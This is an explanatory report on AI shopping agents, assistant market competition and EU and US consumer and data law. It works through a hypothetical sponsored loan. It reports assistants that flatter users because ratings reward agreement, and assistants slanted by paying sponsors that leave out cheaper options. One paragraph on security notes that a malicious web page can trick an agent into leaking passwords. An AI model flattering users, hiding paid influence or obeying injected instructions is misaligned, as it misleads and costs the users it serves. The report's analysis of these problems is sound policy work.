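*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Perplexity ruling helps agents that run on the user's own computer, because platforms can't easily use American hacking laws to keep them out. An agent advocate could run this way. However, customers agree to Amazon's terms, so using an agent in breach of those terms could put their accounts at risk. The Daily Upside adds that shops could let agents in and then adjust prices to cancel out the savings the agents find.

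Security is a better reason for restrictions. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords or taking actions its user never wanted, and an agent that connects many services gives an attacker more to steal. Marro and Torr suggest giving each agent a signed list of permissions, checking every action against it, and being able to stop or reverse what the agent does. The checks would have to be fast and rarely interrupt the user, which is still difficult. In the Perplexity case, though, the court found Amazon's evidence of such risks weak. Only one of the risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and it was a site other than Amazon.

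Sites that depend on advertising lose money when agents visit instead of people, and Marro and Torr accept that agents should pay the same fees as other software. Such fees give owners another means of control, because a high enough fee can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban, as the Commission concluded about WhatsApp. Agent advocates also need computing power, and Kapoor and colleagues expect that most people's devices won't be able to run good enough models for some time.

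Even if agents open up the platforms, power may pass to whoever owns the most popular agent, a risk Marro and Torr recognise. That owner could demand payment from shops that want to reach its users. In the dispute over Muse, one large platform owner is trying to sell to another's customers, so a victory for Meta would give shoppers more choice but also give Meta more influence over what they buy. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks the more basic question of whether shoppers want agents to buy things for them at all.

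### How much competition there is

The market for assistants is much less concentrated than the market for search. Kapoor and colleagues put Google's share of search at close to 90 per cent. This is equivalent to a market of about 1.2 equal-sized search engines, compared with 2.4 equal-sized assistants by the same calculation. Google's strength in search, browsers and phones has not made Gemini the leading assistant in the United States, and OpenAI had none of these products when it launched ChatGPT.

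New assistants such as Muse can also grow quickly, but Meta already had billions of users to offer Muse to. Muse's growth is therefore better evidence that one platform can enter another's market than that a small company can. Perplexity is more of a newcomer, and its shopping assistant has been in litigation for much of the time it has existed.

Some assistants compete by being good at particular tasks, and many users divide their tasks between assistants. This helps smaller companies survive, but it can also hide concentration. Suppose two assistants each had half of all use, but people took all their programming questions to one and all their personal problems to the other. The overall market would look evenly divided, yet everyone seeking personal advice would get it from the same company.

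Open-weight models make it cheaper to enter the market, because a company can build an assistant without training its own model. Kapoor and colleagues list Meta, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral among the developers that have published capable open-weight models. They warn that licences will probably forbid agents that take revenue from the developer's own platform. A developer can also publish the weights of one model and keep those of the next private.

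Assistants built on the same model may share its biases, so there may be fewer independent advisers than brands. Suppose eight equally popular assistants used two models, four on each, and got all their bias from those models. The typical bias of the average advice would be 0.71s, compared with 0.35s for eight independent assistants, and worse than with today's market shares. But outsiders are more likely to find a bias in an open-weight model, because they can test a single unchanging copy with thousands of invented profiles.

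## Laws and designs meant to protect users

Competition gives users alternatives, but a slanted assistant can do a lot of harm before they leave. Laws and design choices can protect users earlier, when a company collects data, builds a profile, trains the model or generates a reply. They can also make leaving easier. The table lists the main laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | What it mainly affects |
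|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | In force since 2018 | Collection, profiles and some exports |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, EU | In force | Replies that mislead customers |
| AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation, EU | In force since February 2025 | Training and replies |
| Digital Services Act, EU | In force; ChatGPT's extra duties are due by January 2027 | Advertising, recommendations and outside inspection |
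| Digital Markets Act, EU | In force for designated services | Exit and connections to rivals |
| Digital Fairness Act, EU | Proposed in November 2026 | Deceptive design and agents that buy things |
| Companion chatbot law (SB 243), California | In force since January 2026 | Replies from companion chatbots |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, US | In force | Broken promises and unfair practices |

### Collection and the profile

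Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people why it is using the data, and collect no more than it needs for that purpose. It usually needs explicit consent to use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. If someone objects to the use of their data for direct marketing, the company must stop using it that way.

These rules limit an assistant less than they limit a shop, for example, because almost any fact about a person might one day help an assistant answer a question. Consent also depends on how a company asks for it. France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making tracking cookies harder to refuse than to accept. It cited studies in which fewer people agreed when the first screen had a "refuse all" button. An assistant that asks for access to someone's email halfway through a useful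 task could similarly make them more likely to agree.

The GDPR also lets people see, correct and, in many cases, delete their data, including conclusions a company has drawn about them. A well-designed profile would link each entry to the remark it came from, give it an expiry date and show which entries shaped a reply. If the entry "dislikes paperwork" had moved a loan that required no documents to the top of a list, the borrower could see that and delete the entry.

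Users can't easily tell whether a deleted entry still affects an assistant's replies, but an auditor can test this. They could tell the assistant about an invented kiwi allergy, delete the information everywhere and then ask many times for a fruit salad. If kiwi appeared less often than in replies to a new account, the system had probably kept some trace of the allergy.

It is unclear how many people would bother to maintain such a profile. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposed Digital Fairness Act still leaves too much responsibility with users.

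### Keeping the profile out of some answers

An unpersonalised mode protects people without requiring them to check every entry. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to be classified this way. The requirement could cover the apps ChatGPT suggests, but it is less clear whether a personalised answer counts as a recommender system's output.

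Switching off all personalisation also removes useful information, such as a user's allergies. A narrower design would withhold the profile only when a question has the same answer for everybody, such as how often food trucks fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured more unwarranted agreement when a profile came directly before the message, which supports this design. But withholding the profile would not remove all flattery, since the models that Jain and colleagues tested often cleared users of blame even with no background information.

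Many questions mix general facts with personal ones. To answer "Can I afford a food truck?", an assistant needs both the failure rate of food trucks and the user's debts. The software could first have a model write down the general facts without access to the user's profile, then have it adapt the reply to the user while keeping every price and warning. This takes more computing power. A simple check could catch a missing number, but a warning worded too gently to notice would be harder to catch.

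### The training goal

Changing how a company trains its model can help all its users at once. Two of the collections of human ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied differed widely in how raters judged replies to unfounded claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer, the more agreeable reply won more often by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, it won less often by 2.3 points.

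The collections differed in their questions, raters and instructions, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. But it suggests that a company can reduce the reward for flattery without giving up human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that training does not reward agreement most when the user needs correcting.

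Companies could also ask users to judge advice later, once they know more about the results. A borrower might give the assistant five stars for praising a food truck plan, but only two stars a year later. If the advice was about a loan, the later question should include the price of the cheaper loan, since a borrower who never learns about it may remain satisfied. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues gives some support for asking later, because users who regretted acting on advice tended to rate it poorly.

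But later ratings arrive slowly, and few people may give them. The assistant may also have changed the values that people use to judge it. These ratings may therefore work better for checking a model trained in other ways than as the main reward in training.

To keep advertising goals from influencing the model that answers users, the company would have to exclude advertising revenue from the reward used to train the model and from the measures used to choose between versions of it. An auditor could check a list of those measures for any that indirectly favour versions that bring in more revenue.

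### The AI Act's test applied to a sponsored loan

Suppose the borrower lives in the EU, and a lender that charges 15 per cent has paid the platform owner to favour its loan. The assistant recommends that loan on the grounds that it needs no documents, and leaves out the credit union's cheaper one. Every statement in the reply is true, but it doesn't mention the payment. The borrower takes the loan and pays about $1,500 too much over five years.

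The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the Act's ban on manipulation applies only when four conditions are all met. The first, which is easy to prove, is that someone has placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.

The second condition is that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's examples include highly persuasive messages tailored with personal data, and drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. The company need not have intended the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn to manipulate because human ratings reward it.

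The owner could argue that the loan suits someone who hates forms, and that personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, a point the Commission accepts. A regulator would then have to show that the payment changed the assistant's reply. It would need the contract, the profile and instructions the model received, and replies from the same model without the deal. Regulators can demand records, but the company may not have kept the exact text the model received before a particular reply.

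The third condition is that the technique materially distorts the person's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice they would not otherwise have made. The technique only needs to have this effect, even if that was not the aim. The Commission regards knowing the available options as part of an informed decision, which helps the borrower's case. Regulators normally consider an average person in the affected group, but they can consider a particular individual when the manipulation is personalised.

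In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, active promotion more than doubled the share of people choosing a sponsored book, which illustrates what evidence of distortion might look like. If the promotion deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, about 56 per cent of those who chose one would not have done so without it. A similar experiment with loans could show that active promotion often changes decisions, but not whether it changed a particular borrower's decision.

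The fourth condition, significant harm, may be the hardest to prove. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Paying about $25 more a month could be serious for someone struggling with debt, but a court might see it as an ordinary bad deal. The Commission also expects the effect on each person to be significant, so small losses spread over a million borrowers might not qualify, even if the total is large.

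There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted decision and the harm. The Commission asks whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. A company that tested whether its assistant left out cheaper loans, and fixed the problem, would have a much better defence than one that never checked.

The owner would therefore have a fair chance of escaping this ban, especially on the question of harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so courts may take a different view.

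A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission says over-indebtedness may count as such a situation, and gives the example of advertising predatory financial products to people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty. The regulator would have to show that the borrower's $10,000 debt amounts to over-indebtedness and that the assistant exploited it.

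A borrower's dislike of paperwork would not count as a vulnerability under the EU's AI Act. Before the Act passed, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* proposed treating measurable psychological differences as vulnerabilities if someone exploits them, and counting lost time and autonomy as harms. Those changes would have strengthened the borrower's case considerably.

The late-night loan offer is also hard to classify, because tiredness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities and the assistant told the borrower about the timing. But telling the borrower would not by itself make the offer legal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the first ban can also apply when people know about a technique but can't resist it.

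### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

The borrower may have a stronger case under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and it bans companies from hiding payments for a higher position in search results. A company might argue that a written answer is not a search result, but the ban on misleading omissions could still apply.

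The European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, but this gives users only limited protection against slanted replies. The Act's rules on deceptive design and advertising labels apply to online platforms, which publish material from their users, and not to search engines. As one of the largest search engines, ChatGPT must assess and reduce risks to society and keep a public archive of advertisements. It must meet these additional duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The DSA Observatory (2026) criticises the Act for not dealing directly with harmful designs meant to increase engagement.

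The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes broader consumer rules that the Commission proposed in November 2026. They would require any business with an online interface to avoid designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but did not include one in the proposal's article on personalised advertising. That article would ban advertising based on profiling only when the trader uses sensitive data or knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor.

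California's companion chatbot law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes some business and customer-service tools, but could cover a general assistant with memory. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. It must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law doesn't require operators to disclose a sponsor's influence on loan advice.

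The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. If a company falsely promised that advertising did not influence its assistant's answers, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive. An unfairness case would require substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits did not outweigh. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about companion chatbots and how the companies make money from user engagement. The orders were not findings that the companies had broken the law.

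### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require the company that owns an assistant to put the user's interests first, not just disclose its conflicts of interest. A human adviser with such a duty can't recommend an expensive loan just because the lender pays a commission. If a company were paid for an assistant's recommendation, a court could require the company to prove that the assistant would have given the same advice without the payment. Putting the burden of proof on the company would help because it has the records needed as evidence.

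The proposed Digital Fairness Act includes limited protections for users of AI agents that can make contracts on their behalf. Users could choose to approve every purchase, only some purchases or none. If the agent's provider received a payment or had another conflict of interest, the agent would always have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, describes this as a duty of loyalty and predicts that it will favour agents funded by subscriptions, since agents funded by commissions would have to keep stopping to ask for confirmation.

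The proposal is weaker than a human adviser's duty of loyalty, because an agent could propose a poor deal as long as it disclosed the payment. People who see many such notices may approve them automatically, and labels had uncertain effects in the e-book experiment. The rule also excludes financial services, so it would not cover the borrower's loan. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says that whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved still needs consideration.

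A stronger duty would need rules that define the user's interest, because the cheapest loan is not always the best one. The rules could require the assistant to rely only on preferences the user had confirmed.

### The right to leave

The GDPR gives people a right to move data they have provided to one company to another in a usable format. Regulators interpret this to include data about a person's activity, but not conclusions the company has drawn from it. The borrower could therefore take old chats to a new assistant, but could not demand a portable copy of what the old one had inferred.

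The Digital Markets Act goes further for services the Commission designated as important gateways between businesses and consumers. Their owners must offer free, continuous and real-time access to users' data, and some must let rivals connect to features of their operating systems or virtual assistants. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls connected devices. This definition fits an assistant that books a table or shops for its user better than one that only answers questions.

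None of the 22 services that the European Commission first designated under the Digital Markets Act, in September 2023, was a virtual assistant. Hogan Lovells' *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection scrutiny* (June 2026) was still discussing how the Act "could play a role". Google Search was one of the 22, so EU users can authorise a rival assistant to receive their search history continuously. The Act gives them no equivalent right to the memories ChatGPT stores about them unless a designation covers ChatGPT.

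Portability can fail even when the law requires it. A new model may not use old notes well, and a platform may have less reason to maintain memories that users can take elsewhere. Moving a complete history also exposes more private information if someone steals the file or the new company misuses it. Users who run agent advocates on their own devices could avoid some of these transfers but would still need access to the services where they shop and communicate.

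### Audits and researchers' access

An audit with matched accounts compares an assistant's replies to users who appear the same except for one detail. Researchers could invent two sets of borrowers, identical except that one set dislikes paperwork, and ask the same loan question from every account. If a particular lender appeared in 20 per cent of replies to one set and 40 per cent of replies to the other, the researchers would need about 80 replies to each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

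Researchers need more replies when they don't know in advance which profile entries matter. If they tested 1,000 entries at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would appear to matter by chance alone. A stricter threshold to avoid these false positives would raise the number of replies needed to about 250 per entry, or roughly 250,000 in all. A regulator could collect that many more easily than a university team, which might also lose its test accounts if the platform forbids invented users.

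An assistant can legitimately recommend a loan with fewer forms because the user dislikes paperwork, so auditors would also need a copy of the assistant that they could run without the sponsor's influence to check whether the sponsor affected the recommendation.

The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data about risks to society in the EU, and requires yearly independent audits of the largest services. These rules will apply to ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Access to data would help researchers look for slanted advice, but they would still need OpenAI's cooperation to give randomly chosen users a different assistant.

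### Objections to stronger rules

Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued during the public consultation that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would duplicate existing rules. They are partly right, since European law already bans some hidden payments. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog shows that the proposal would close a gap, because the Digital Services Act's ban on deceptive design applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by older consumer and data protection laws.

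The blog also argues that the proposed 12-month deadline is short for a law that could require businesses across the internet to redesign their websites. Large companies can usually absorb such costs more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could strengthen the platform owners they are meant to restrain. Limiting the most expensive audits to large services would help. The Digital Services Act takes a similar approach, reserving its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

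The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. That is about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time and covers practices such as subscriptions and games as well as AI agents, so it doesn't show how much harm the rules for assistants would prevent.

Some companies fear that broad bans would discourage useful personalisation. The AI Act partly addresses this by exempting research done before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission also distinguishes manipulation from recommendations that are transparent and give users control. Companies still have to judge in advance when a persuasive reply might become manipulation and cause significant harm.

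Stronger oversight can also threaten privacy. *Digital Fairness in the EU*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that some proposed protections rely on expanded surveillance. An audit could also require a company to keep intimate conversations it would otherwise delete. Auditors can avoid much of this risk by using invented accounts, or by running their analysis inside the company's systems and taking away only totals. A regulator investigating one person's complaint would still need that person's records, but could ask for their permission.

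Another objection is that adults should be free to choose a flattering assistant, or a free, sponsored one. Rules that require honesty about payments leave people that choice. Rules about tone are harder to justify, since someone may reasonably want encouragement after a divorce. One compromise would be to let users choose how gently the assistant speaks, but require it to include important prices and warnings in every case.
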